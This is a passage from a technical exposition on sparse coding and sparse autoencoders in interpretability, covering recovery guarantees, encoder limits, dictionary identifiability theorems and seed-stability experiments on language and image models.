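holds for every set $T$ of at most $S$ atoms and all coefficients $c$ on them. $D_T$ is the dictionary restricted to those atoms. If $\delta_S$ is small, every set of $S$ atoms behaves almost like an orthonormal set, and the dictionary has the *restricted isometry property*, or RIP.

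If $\delta_{2k} < 1$, no two codes with $k$ active atoms can produce the same data, because their difference involves at most $2k$ atoms and $D$ cannot map it to zero. A stronger condition, such as $\delta_k + \delta_{2k} + \delta_{3k} < \tfrac14$, guarantees that basis pursuit finds the code.

The gain is largest for random dictionaries. The coherence guarantee requires the number of dimensions $m$ to grow with the square of $k$, whereas random dictionaries satisfy the RIP with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $k \ln(p/k)$. For a fixed number of atoms $p$, this bound grows more slowly than $k$.

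The constant matters a great deal in practice, and the first proved values were very poor. When there are half as many dimensions as atoms, Candes and Tao's theorem covers codes with at most 0.023 per cent of the atoms active, which is less than one atom out of 4,096. But in their experiments, basis pursuit recovered codes with up to about 17 per cent active, or roughly 700 out of 4,096.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave an $\ell_1$ solver the true random dictionary, with $p$ between 50 and 200 atoms and $k$ between 3 and 10 of them active. Recovery became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions $m$ passed about $2k\ln(p/k)$. If that rule extends to 4,096 atoms with 40 active, about 370 dimensions are enough. An $\ell_1$ solver would then recover the code almost perfectly with a random dictionary in 768 dimensions, even though this case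 is far outside the coherence guarantee.

A trained dictionary is not random, and checking its RIP directly is infeasible. For $k = 40$, the uniqueness condition concerns every set of 80 atoms, and 4,096 atoms have about $10^{170}$ such sets. Researchers can test only a sample of them, which may reveal a violation but cannot rule one out.

Feature splitting is one reason the condition for basis pursuit may fail. For two atoms of length one, $\delta_2$ equals the absolute value of their cosine. If splitting leaves a single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.9, then $\delta_{2k}$ is at least 0.9, which is too large to meet the condition. The data may still determine the code, but a little noise can move weight from one of the two latents to the other.

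### How the lasso picks the wrong atoms

The lasso, which trades off reconstruction error against the $\ell_1$ penalty, can also return the wrong support, even when there is no noise and only one code fits the data exactly.

Statisticians express the requirement as the *irrepresentable condition*. Let $T$ be the true support and $s$ the signs of the coefficients on it. The condition is that every inactive atom $d_j$ satisfies

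$$\left| d_j^\top D_T (D_T^\top D_T)^{-1} s \right| < 1 .$$

When the active atoms are at right angles to each other, the left side is the sum of $d_j$'s cosines with them, each multiplied by the sign of that active atom's coefficient. The condition then limits how much an inactive atom can resemble the active ones in total. If the left side exceeds 1 for some inactive atom, no choice of $\lambda$ gives the right atoms with the right signs.

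Take three atoms in three dimensions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1, 0), \quad d_3 = (\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13).$$

They are linearly independent, so each data vector has exactly one code. Let the true code be $(1, 1, 0)$, which gives $x = (1, 1, 0)$. The third atom is inactive, but its cosines with the other two add up to $\tfrac43$, so the condition fails. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and $\tfrac13$, the lasso solution is

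$$z = (1 - 3\lambda,\; 1 - 3\lambda,\; 3\lambda).$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the solution is $(0.7, 0.7, 0.3)$, with all three atoms active. Raising $\lambda$ to get a sparser code makes the recovery worse. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the solution is $(0, 0, 0.83)$, which keeps only the atom that is absent from the true code.

This happens because one unit of atom 3 replaces part of the contribution of both other atoms, but the penalty counts it only once. Tropp's *cumulative coherence* captures this kind of problem by adding up an atom's overlaps with several others, whereas ordinary coherence is the largest overlap between any two atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit also picks atom 3 first here, because atom 3's inner product with $x$ is $\tfrac43$ and each true atom's is 1.

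Basis pursuit recovers the correct code in this example because only one code reproduces $x$. A test that Candes and Tao use in their proof also shows the difference. Basis pursuit succeeds if the active atoms are linearly independent and some vector $w$ has an inner product with each active atom equal to the sign of that atom's coefficient, and an inner product with every inactive atom smaller than 1 in absolute value. The vector $w = (1, 1, -2)$ passes. The irrepresentable condition requires the test to pass for the $w$ that is a linear combination of the active atoms, which here is $(1, 1, 0)$, and that vector fails.

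For interpretability, the risk arises when a dictionary contains two separate features and an atom resembling their combination. An analyst could then see the combined latent fire when the network represents only the two separate features. This becomes more likely as the code gets sparser.

### Codes that cannot be negative

Most SAEs produce only non-negative codes, whereas the theorems above allow entries of either sign. Requiring non-negative entries leaves fewer alternatives to the true code.

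With the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the data vector $(1, 0)$ has infinitely many signed codes, including $(0, -\tfrac43, \tfrac53)$, but its only non-negative code is $(1, 0, 0)$. In general, if $z$ is a non-negative code, any other non-negative code for the same data vector has the form $z + h$, where $Dh = 0$ and $h$ is negative only where $z$ is positive. If every non-zero $h$ with $Dh = 0$ has more than $k$ negative entries, a non-negative code with $k$ active atoms is therefore the only non-negative code for its data vector. Any solver that enforces non-negativity will then find it without a sparsity penalty.

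Some dictionaries fail this test completely. In Shi and colleagues' example of three atoms at 120 degrees to one another, $h = (1, 1, 1)$ has no negative entries, so a sparsity penalty is still needed.

Non-negativity also makes coherence a misleading measure. An atom and its opposite have a coherence of 1, so the guarantee does not cover even one active atom. Such a pair is ambiguous if coefficients can be negative, because $(3, 0)$ and $(0, -3)$ give the same data. With non-negative coefficients, the smallest code for that data is $(3, 0)$, and the two features are confused only when both are active. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained often stored features as opposite pairs.

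Non-negativity also makes the irrepresentable condition one-sided. An inactive atom can enter a non-negative lasso solution only with a positive coefficient, so an atom that points away from the active atoms does not violate the condition. But in the three-atom example, all the overlaps and coefficients are positive, so non-negativity does not help.

### Shrinkage

Even when the lasso finds the right atoms, it makes their coefficients too small. Robert Tibshirani described this bias when he introduced the lasso in 1996. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Wright and Sharkey identified the same effect in SAEs in 2024 and called it *feature suppression*.

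The remedies separate the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is:

- A *gated* SAE computes the two in separate steps, which keeps the penalty's pull away from the magnitudes.
- A *JumpReLU* SAE sets a pre-activation to zero if it lies below a threshold, and otherwise passes it on unchanged. With a threshold of 1, an input of 3 stays 3, where soft thresholding would return 2.
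- A *TopK* SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at full size.

These changes correct magnitudes but don't reliably correct the support. In the three-atom example, an encoder whose weights equal the atoms produces pre-activations of 1, 1 and $\tfrac43$. TopK with $k = 1$ then selects the third atom without shrinking its activation.

Statisticians often correct for shrinkage by keeping the lasso's support and refitting the coefficients on it by least squares. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this on SAEs trained on synthetic data with 5,000 true features, of which 10 were active at a time. Refitting made the codes worse because the supports were wrong. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, and fewer than 1 per cent of them matched an active feature. The TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, but only 3 per cent of them were correct.

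### The amortisation gap

The results so far concern procedures that solve a separate problem for each input. An SAE's encoder instead computes a code in a single pass. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between that code and the best code that a full search could find.

Recovering the code with a purely linear map takes far more dimensions than non-linear recovery. In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with a million features and 100 of them active at once, non-linear recovery needs on the order of 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. The layers of a typical language model have a few thousand dimensions, which falls between these figures. An SAE encoder is a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity, so it is not obvious which figure applies to it.

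O'Neill and colleagues proved that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when the dictionary satisfies the RIP and a full search would succeed. For a ReLU encoder without a bias, the argument is as follows:

1. Let $G = W_{\text{enc}} D$. This $p \times p$ matrix turns the true code into pre-activations. Because it passes through only $m$ dimensions, its rank is at most $m$.
2. When only atom $i$ is active, with coefficient 1, latent $i$ must output 1, so $G_{ii} = 1$.
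3. When atoms $i$ and $j$ are both active with coefficient 1, latent $i$ must still output 1. Its pre-activation is now $G_{ii} + G_{ij}$, so $G_{ij} = 0$.
4. This holds for every pair, so $G$ is the identity matrix, whose rank is $p$. But $p$ is larger than $m$, which is a contradiction.

The same algebra shows that JumpReLU and TopK encoders cannot recover the code exactly, because the latents they keep active also output their linear pre-activations. These encoders may still identify the support correctly.

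The theorem does not show how large or how common the errors are. It requires exact recovery of every possible code, whereas O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier positive results for ReLU autoencoders require success only on most inputs, with weights that start near the true dictionary. The errors can be rare enough to matter little. In Shi and colleagues' example of two rare features stored in a single number, a ReLU reading failed on only one input in ten thousand.

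The size of the gap therefore has to be measured by experiment. O'Neill and colleagues generated codes with 16 entries, 3 of them active, and projected them into 8 dimensions. They scored each method by its *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each true feature with one latent and averages the absolute correlations. A perfect score is 1. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard one, and optimising the code for each input did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10 per cent. The gap was slightly wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the encoders learned from the true codes.

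On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues compared three ways of computing the code, each with 16,896 latents. They scored 500 latents from each with an automated interpretability test like the one Heap and colleagues used. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and the locally competitive algorithm. This counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder would extract unnatural features, although Heap and colleagues' results with randomised networks show that such scores are weak evidence of what a network has learned. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the lower score of the locally competitive algorithm, which infers the code iteratively, to their unoptimised implementation.

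### Learned iterations and BeFOND

There are ways to iterate without paying the full price. The standard iterative solver for the lasso, called ISTA, repeats the step

$$z \leftarrow S\big(z + \eta\, D^\top (x - Dz)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $S$ is soft thresholding at $\eta\lambda$. A variant called FISTA adds momentum and converges faster. If $z$ starts at zero, the first step is $S(\eta D^\top x)$, a linear map followed by a threshold, which is also the form of a ReLU SAE. The later steps do what the SAE cannot, namely subtract the part of each atom's evidence that other atoms already explain.

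In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun turned a fixed number of these steps into the layers of a neural network and trained the matrices and thresholds instead of deriving them from $D$. Their method, LISTA, reaches in 10 to 20 layers the solution quality that FISTA reaches in 100 or more iterations. The rank argument no longer applies, because each layer revises the previous layer's code. But each layer has a matrix with $p^2$ entries, or 268 million for 16,384 latents.

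*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, an iterative method with no encoder. BeFOND treats each latent as either on or off and repeatedly updates the probability that the latent is on. Latents with overlapping atoms suppress one another, much as in the locally competitive algorithm. Under ordinary gradient descent, rarely active atoms receive small updates on average, so BeFOND also rescales the updates to make rare and common atoms learn at a similar rate.

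Vafaii and colleagues also prove a limit on one-pass encoders that does not depend on rank. Suppose the data are sums of on-or-off features plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection of $x$ can give the exact probability that the feature is on. This is because the correct weight for each piece of evidence depends on the rest of the input, but a single projection uses fixed weights. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on all the others.

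In synthetic tests with known atoms, BeFOND recovered the dictionary better than the SAEs did, and its lead grew as the atoms overlapped more. Switching off the interactions between latents reduced recovery. Vafaii and colleagues then trained it on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens and up to 524,288 latents:

| Result at 524,288 latents | BeFOND | Best one-pass SAE, same data | Released JumpReLU SAE, 8 billion tokens |
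|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one latent (accuracy) | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Changing one attribute while preserving others | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.756 |

The improvement in concept detection is small, and it shrinks when the classifier may use five latents. The improvement in targeted edits is larger. Training takes 12 to 14 times as long as for a comparable TopK-style SAE.

These gains can't be credited to better inference alone. Another method in the comparison also refined its codes iteratively but updated its atoms with a standard optimiser. It scored 0.751 and 0.685, below the one-pass SAEs on both tests. In other work that Vafaii and colleagues review, extra ISTA steps on a trained SAE improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well its latents predicted concepts, and autoencoders based on matching pursuit showed a similar pattern.

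### Swapping the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested directly whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. They generated data from known random dictionaries with 50 to 10,000 atoms, usually with 10 active, and trained several kinds of SAE. They then kept each SAE's atoms and replaced its encoder with FISTA, run separately for each input. For comparison, they ran FISTA with the true dictionary and with one learned by classical alternation, which also uses FISTA to compute the codes during training. Some test data contained combinations of features absent from the training data.

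Replacing the SAEs' encoder with FISTA barely helped. The SAEs scored an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder. Classical dictionary learning scored 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked, and FISTA with the true atoms scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size. The SAEs' atoms had the right lengths but the wrong directions, which a better solver cannot correct.

There are some exceptions. With 100 features, a TopK SAE learned atoms with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones and an MCC of about 0.87, close to classical dictionary learning, but its advantage disappeared at larger sizes. How much FISTA helps also depends on its penalty $\lambda$. The main comparison used $\lambda = 0.1$, but with 5,000 features and $\lambda$ near 0.5, FISTA raised the score of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4. The appendix also reports consistent gains from switching to FISTA,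 mostly on new combinations of features. Inference matters somewhat, then, but the distance to the true dictionary remained large at every $\lambda$.

These results are compatible with those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that per-input optimisation helped most clearly when they supplied the true dictionary. Better inference helps when the atoms are good, and most SAEs in these tests did not have good atoms.

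However, the swap takes place after training, so it cannot show why the atoms are bad. A poor encoder may produce a poor dictionary, because the encoder's codes determine how each atom moves during training. Another experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues supports this explanation. They took the atoms of trained SAEs with 100 latents and continued training them on the same data by classical alternation, with FISTA supplying the codes. The MCC of the TopK SAE's atoms rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, and all the SAEs' atoms ended up as good as those that classical learning found from a random start.

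Classical learning also failed at 5,000 features and above, where its atoms had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Iterative inference during training is therefore not enough to recover the true atoms at that size, and most SAEs for language models are larger.

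## When an unknown dictionary can be identified

The true dictionary of a real network is unknown, so a solver has to learn the atoms from the same data as the codes. We can ask whether the data are enough to identify the atoms before asking whether training finds them.

Suppose that the data vectors come from a dictionary $D$ with $p$ atoms, through codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The dictionary is *identifiable* if every rival $D'$ that also has $p$ atoms, and also reproduces the data with at most $k$ of them at a time, satisfies

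$$D = D' P S .$$

The matrix $P$ reorders the atoms, and the diagonal matrix $S$ rescales them and may flip their signs. If every atom must have length one, only the order and the signs remain undetermined, and requiring nonnegative coefficients determines the signs.

Where a dictionary is identifiable, any method that reproduces the data with sufficiently sparse codes has found the true atoms, whatever route it took.

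### Uniqueness theorems and their sample sizes

In the simplest case, each data vector has one active atom and is a multiple of it, so one example per atom is enough. For each true atom, a rival dictionary must contain a parallel one. If no two true atoms are parallel, they cannot share a rival atom, so the $p$ rival atoms match the $p$ true ones.

If each data vector uses two atoms, the vectors with support $\{1, 2\}$ lie in the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2, and those with support $\{1, 3\}$ lie in the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 3. These planes intersect in the line through atom 1, so the intersections of the planes give the directions of the atoms. The hard part is to show that any other dictionary that fits the data with two atoms per vector produces the same planes.

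Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved this for any $k$ by counting. The true dictionary and the rival each have $\binom{p}{k}$ possible supports, so among $k\binom{p}{k}$ data vectors from one true support, at least $k$ must share a support in the rival's coding. If the vectors have no accidental linear dependence, those $k$ determine the whole $k$-dimensional space, so the rival atoms in the shared support span it too. Repeating this for every true support takes $k\binom{p}{k}^2$ samples, and a combinatorial lemma then extracts the atoms from the spaces. The true dictionary must satisfy the *spark condition*, which means that no two codes with $k$ active atoms give the same data. The proof assumes nothing similar about the rival.

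Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein had proved an earlier version in 2006 with only $(k+1)\binom{p}{k}$ samples, at least $k+1$ for every possible support, but under stricter premises. Every code had exactly $k$ active atoms, any $k+1$ vectors from different supports had to be linearly independent, and the alternative dictionary and its codes had to meet the same conditions as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer reach the same sample size without restricting the alternative dictionary, if the coefficients are random.

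For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ possible supports. The smaller bound is then about $10^{98}$ samples, and the larger one is about $4 \times 10^{194}$. The released Gemma autoencoder in Vafaii and colleagues' comparison was trained on 8 billion tokens, which is fewer than $10^{10}$.

These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and in practice far fewer samples often seem to be enough. In one experiment that Hillar and Sommer describe, a random matrix compressed patches of natural images to half as many dimensions before sparse coding. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar Gabor-like atoms, so learning had found much the same codes as it does on full patches. This is encouraging for interpretability, because superposition would also compress sparse features into fewer dimensions.

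Other theorems require fewer samples but answer different questions. In 2010, Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass asked only whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of the $\ell_1$ objective. They found that for square dictionaries with sufficiently incoherent atoms and random sparse codes, a number of samples proportional to $p \log p$ is typically enough. A search that starts near a local minimum can settle there, but there may be other minima elsewhere. Two years later, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright proved that a similar number of samples determines a square dictionary outright, and gave an efficient algorithm that finds it when at most about $\sqrt{p}$ atoms are active. However, a square dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions, so these results don't cover superposition.

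In 2019, Charles Garfinkle and Christopher Hillar studied overcomplete dictionaries with noisy data. They showed that any other dictionary that almost reproduces the data must have almost the same atoms, with an error proportional to the noise. The data need not contain every possible support, and a number of supports that grows only polynomially with $p$ can be enough. Their theorem concerns uniqueness and does not supply a fast algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues proved that alternating between updating the codes and the atoms can recover an overcomplete dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that this guarantee requires starting close to the true dictionary; SAEs usually start from random weights.

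### What network activations supply

Sample size is the easiest premise to meet, at least if the $p \log p$ rule extends beyond square dictionaries. For 4,096 atoms, $p \ln p$ is about 34,000, far less than 8 billion tokens. Even a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears about 800 times in 8 billion.

Exact sparsity is much more doubtful. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained a standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M for *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, and it failed to reconstruct about 17 per cent of the squared length of the activation vectors. The remainder may contain weak features, curved structures like the circles for days and months, or noise. A theorem whose error grows with the noise gives only a weak guarantee when the remainder is this large.

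The supports are also a problem, because Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires examples of every combination of 40 features, including combinations that no text contains. Weaker theorems still require features to appear separately. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) writes that network activations "flout these hypotheses because their features co-occur". The earlier example of two features that always occur together is the extreme case. Levine lists the general case as an open problem, asking when, given correlated supports, every minimum of the $\ell_1$ objective contains the true directions, and when it merges features that occur together.

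The atoms must also be far enough apart. Random atoms easily meet the spark condition, but Nelson and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues showing that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. The classical theorems allow coefficients of either sign, so they do not cover a dictionary with an exactly opposite pair. An analyst can also examine only the learned dictionary, and the true one may be better or worse conditioned.

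### More atoms than features

All these theorems assume that the rival dictionary has the same number of atoms as the true one, or at least limit its size. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a learned dictionary may have more atoms than the true one, in which case it is *over-realised*.

Surplus atoms can end up representing combinations of features instead of going unused. Suppose that the true atoms are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that the two features are sometimes active together at equal strength. The data vector $(1, 1)$ then has a true code with two active atoms and an $\ell_1$ penalty of 2. A third unit-length atom along the diagonal reproduces the vector alone, at a penalty of 1.41. The objective is therefore lower for a dictionary that includes an atom for the combination. This dictionary still contains both true atoms, but it doesn't indicate that the third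 is a combination of them.

Searching with more atoms than the true dictionary contains can also make the true ones easier to find, as Jeremias Sulam, Chong You and Zhihui Zhu found in classical dictionary learning. A second step can then prune the rest. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for SAEs in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated data from 1,000 features and trained a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents. For 85 per cent of the features, at least one latent's encoder weights had a cosine above 0.95 with the true direction. This score is based on the best-matching latent for each feature, so computing it requires knowing the features, and it doesn't measure what the other 15,000 or so latents represent.

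### Theorems about autoencoders

An autoencoder can use only the codes its encoder can produce, which changes the analysis. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies autoencoders with *tied weights*, where each latent's encoder weights equal its atom, and with no biases or sparsity penalty. It proves that the true dictionary, with zero weights for any spare latents, minimises the reconstruction loss if overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' small networks.

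The codes may still be wrong. With atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, the true code $(0.5, 1, 0.8)$ gives the data vector $(0.5, 0.2)$, because the contributions of the last two atoms nearly cancel. The autoencoder returns $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, an error that Cui and colleagues call *feature shrinking*. With three atoms at 120 degrees to each other, it returns $(0.3, 0, 0)$ when the true code is $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$, an error they call *feature vanishing*.

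The dictionary is correct in both examples, so these are failures of code recovery. A better encoder would not find the true codes either, because the code $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ reproduces the first data vector exactly with fewer active atoms than the true code, and $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ does the same for the second.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has more than one active feature. If there are also exactly as many latents as features, the true dictionary is the unique optimum. This result requires that no two atoms have a positive inner product, though it does not require polygons. An $m$-dimensional space can hold at most $2m$ such directions, so a 768-dimensional layer could hold no more than 1,536 features. An SAE with 40 of 4,096 latents active is far from meeting either the sparsity condition or this limit on the number of features.

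Tang and colleagues drop the tied weights and treat several architectures together. To make the loss tractable, they include only inputs where a single feature is active. If $a$ is the average number of active features per input and $C$ is the largest loss on any input, the error of this approximation is at most $a^2 C$. This bound is 1 per cent of $C$ when $a = 0.1$, but it is uninformative when $a = 1$ because it equals $C$.

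Within this approximation, they show that zero loss does not imply the right atoms. A small example has the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and two ReLU latents:

- The first latent has encoder weights $(1, 1)$ and the atom $(0, 1)$.
- The second latent has encoder weights $(1, -1)$ and the atom $(1, -1)$.

The first feature activates both latents, whose atoms add up to $(1, 0)$. The second feature activates only the first latent, which gives $(0, 1)$. Reconstruction is perfect, although the second atom is wrong and the first latent responds to both features. But this solution uses two latents for the first feature, and the loss that Tang and colleagues analyse does not penalise this. With TopK at $k = 1$, zero loss on these inputs would require each true direction to be an atom, by the earlier argument for one active atom. The ambiguity therefore comes partly from allowing more active latents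 than are needed to reconstruct the data.

Tang and colleagues also prove that bad stopping points are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent covers several features, there is a *partial minimum* with that division. At a partial minimum, changing only the decoder cannot lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while keeping the division fixed. The earlier two-latent SAE can stop at such a point, with one latent dead and the other covering both features.

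Training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may still escape from a partial minimum. The theorem does not show how often training stops at one, but there is some evidence that training does stop at partial minima. On a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues restarted dead latents partway through training and reached a lower final loss than without the restart.

In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a condition on the trained SAE itself. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a round-trip test that a perfect TopK SAE passes, in which decoding a sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. If every code with $k$ active latents passes, no two of them can decode to the same data, so the dictionary satisfies the spark condition. However, O'Neill and colleagues' rank argument shows that a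 one-pass encoder with an overcomplete dictionary cannot recover every sparse code perfectly. A real SAE can therefore pass the test only on a limited set of codes, which does not establish the spark condition.

### Identifiability on the observed data

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data end with nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. This definition leaves out the true dictionary, so it is weaker than requiring the SAE to recover that dictionary, but researchers can measure it on a real network.

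Two encoders can use the same atoms and still produce different codes. Suppose a dictionary has four atoms in one plane, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. One encoder can write $(1, 1)$ as the sum of the first two, and another as 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes have two active atoms and the same reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues' *impossibility theorem* shows that, for any $k$ of two or more, there are dictionaries for which every continuous sparse encoder can be matched in accuracy by another encoder that has different supports on some inputs. The dictionary in their proof is extreme, since all its atoms lie in a $k$-dimensional space. At the size of a typical SAE, that would confine 4,096 atoms to a 40-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space.

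To exclude such cases, they weaken the restricted isometry property. Their *approximate RIP* covers only the sets of atoms that occur when one combines the supports of two inputs from the data. Under this condition, with constant $\delta < 1$, they prove that two accurate SAEs must nearly agree. The proof follows the picture of crossing planes:

1. The atoms of each observed support span a flat $k$-dimensional patch, and the approximate RIP keeps different patches apart.
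2. If inputs with a given support vary in all $k$ directions and both SAEs reconstruct them well, the second SAE must have nearly the same patch.
3. For each atom, the data must contain two supports that share that atom and no other. Their patches cross along the atom, and the matching patches of the second SAE cross along nearly the same line.
4. Once the atoms match, the codes match too, because the approximate RIP rules out two different codes for nearly the same reconstruction.

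This needs far fewer supports than Hillar and Sommer's theorem does. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original assumption for step 2 was too weak. They strengthened it to require that the varied inputs share a support in the second SAE as well as in the first, and the conclusion still holds.

The theorem tolerates very little reconstruction error. For data vectors of length one, the error may be at most

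$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha + 2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\tfrac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes within a support are. Even with perfectly conditioned atoms ($\delta = 0$) and $\zeta$ near its ceiling of about 1, the limit for $k = 40$ is 0.007, or less than 1 per cent of the vector's length. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a typical error of 38 per cent.

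#### Three changes to the autoencoder

The experiments tested whether changes suggested by the theory improve agreement anyway. All SAEs had 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional data, with 40 active. Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another:

- They let coefficients be negative and kept the 40 largest in absolute value.
- They added a penalty on poorly conditioned sets of atoms.
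- They replaced the one-pass encoder with five learned iterations in the style of LISTA.

The table gives two measures of agreement between runs with different random seeds. The first is the average cosine between matched atoms. The second is the overlap between matched supports, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
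|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| With signed coefficients | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| With conditioning penalty added | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder added | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

On synthetic data with random atoms, the full set of changes made both atoms and codes almost perfectly stable. On real activations, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement of the four. In Pythia, two runs with an overlap of 0.38 shared about 22 of their 40 active latents.

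Signed coefficients account for much of the early gain on synthetic data, but the true codes in that data had negative entries. An SAE with non-negative codes would need two latents for each feature whose coefficient can be positive or negative, and 4,096 latents were too few for that.

Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the learned atoms by orthogonal matching pursuit. On the synthetic data with signed coefficients, this raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91, so the atoms were good and the encoder was the weak part. On Pythia it lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.40. The conditioning penalty raised the 0.40 to 0.47, as the theory suggests, but it reduced the agreement of the SAE's own codes.

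The penalty acts on an average over the chosen atoms, whereas $\delta$ depends on the worst combination of them. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this average is about 0.10. The penalty lowered the value for Pythia from 0.18 to 0.11, so the atoms became nearly as well spread as random ones on average. But an exact linear dependence among 80 atoms can add as little as about 0.01 to the average, so a low value does not show that the approximate RIP holds.

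Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor result on real activations mainly to optimisation. Another explanation is that the activations have no unique sparse code. The synthetic data have one by construction, so a better encoder moves every run towards it. If real activations have many equally good decompositions, a more flexible encoder can improve reconstruction while different runs still find different decompositions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

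Stronger inference does not always reduce agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues used FISTA instead of an encoder to compute every code throughout training. They then refitted the active coefficients without the $\ell_1$ penalty and discouraged similar atoms from being active together. Over 36 configurations on two image models and two language models, the average cosine between matched atoms was 0.84 and the average correlation between matched codes was 0.78. The best SAE on each measure scored about 2 per cent lower for atoms and 12 per cent lower for codes. The contrast is plausibly because FISTA has no trained parameters, whereas the five-step encoder adds a matrix of nearly 17 million weights that can differ between runs.

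### What agreement between runs can show

Reported seed stability varies widely. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of latents were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs. Song and colleagues reported an average agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, close to the 0.81 that Nelson and colleagues measured on Pythia.

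The first figure is the share of latents that pass a test, the second is an average similarity, and the dictionaries differed in size, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Choi and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues themselves found that consistency changed substantially with the configuration.

If two runs both recover the complete true dictionary, they must agree. Suppose an atom from one run and its match from the other each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true atom. Each is then within about 18 degrees of the true atom, so they are within 37 degrees of each other and their cosine is at least 0.8. If the cosine between them is below 0.8, at least one of them must have a cosine below 0.95 with that true atom.

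Disagreement between whole dictionaries is harder to interpret. If a network has more features than the SAE has latents, two runs may find different subsets of the true features. Low stability then shows that neither dictionary is complete, but the latents in both may still correspond to true features.

Agreement between runs does not show that the learned dictionary is correct. Principal components analysis gives the same answer on every run, yet it failed to find the edges in photographs. If two features always occur together, every run may merge them into the same atom. Near-duplicate atoms can also raise the agreement score. When Choi and colleagues used plain sparse coding on the image model CLIP, the atoms from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, but about 9,300 of the 12,288 atoms were near-duplicates.

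On synthetic data, Choi and colleagues found that agreement tracks recovery of the ground truth. Across methods, dictionary sizes and feature frequencies, the correlation was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes. They treat agreement as a complementary measure for real activations and say it does not establish recovery alone. The correlation also comes from data that fit the sparse linear model exactly, where failures mostly produce wrong answers that differ from one another.

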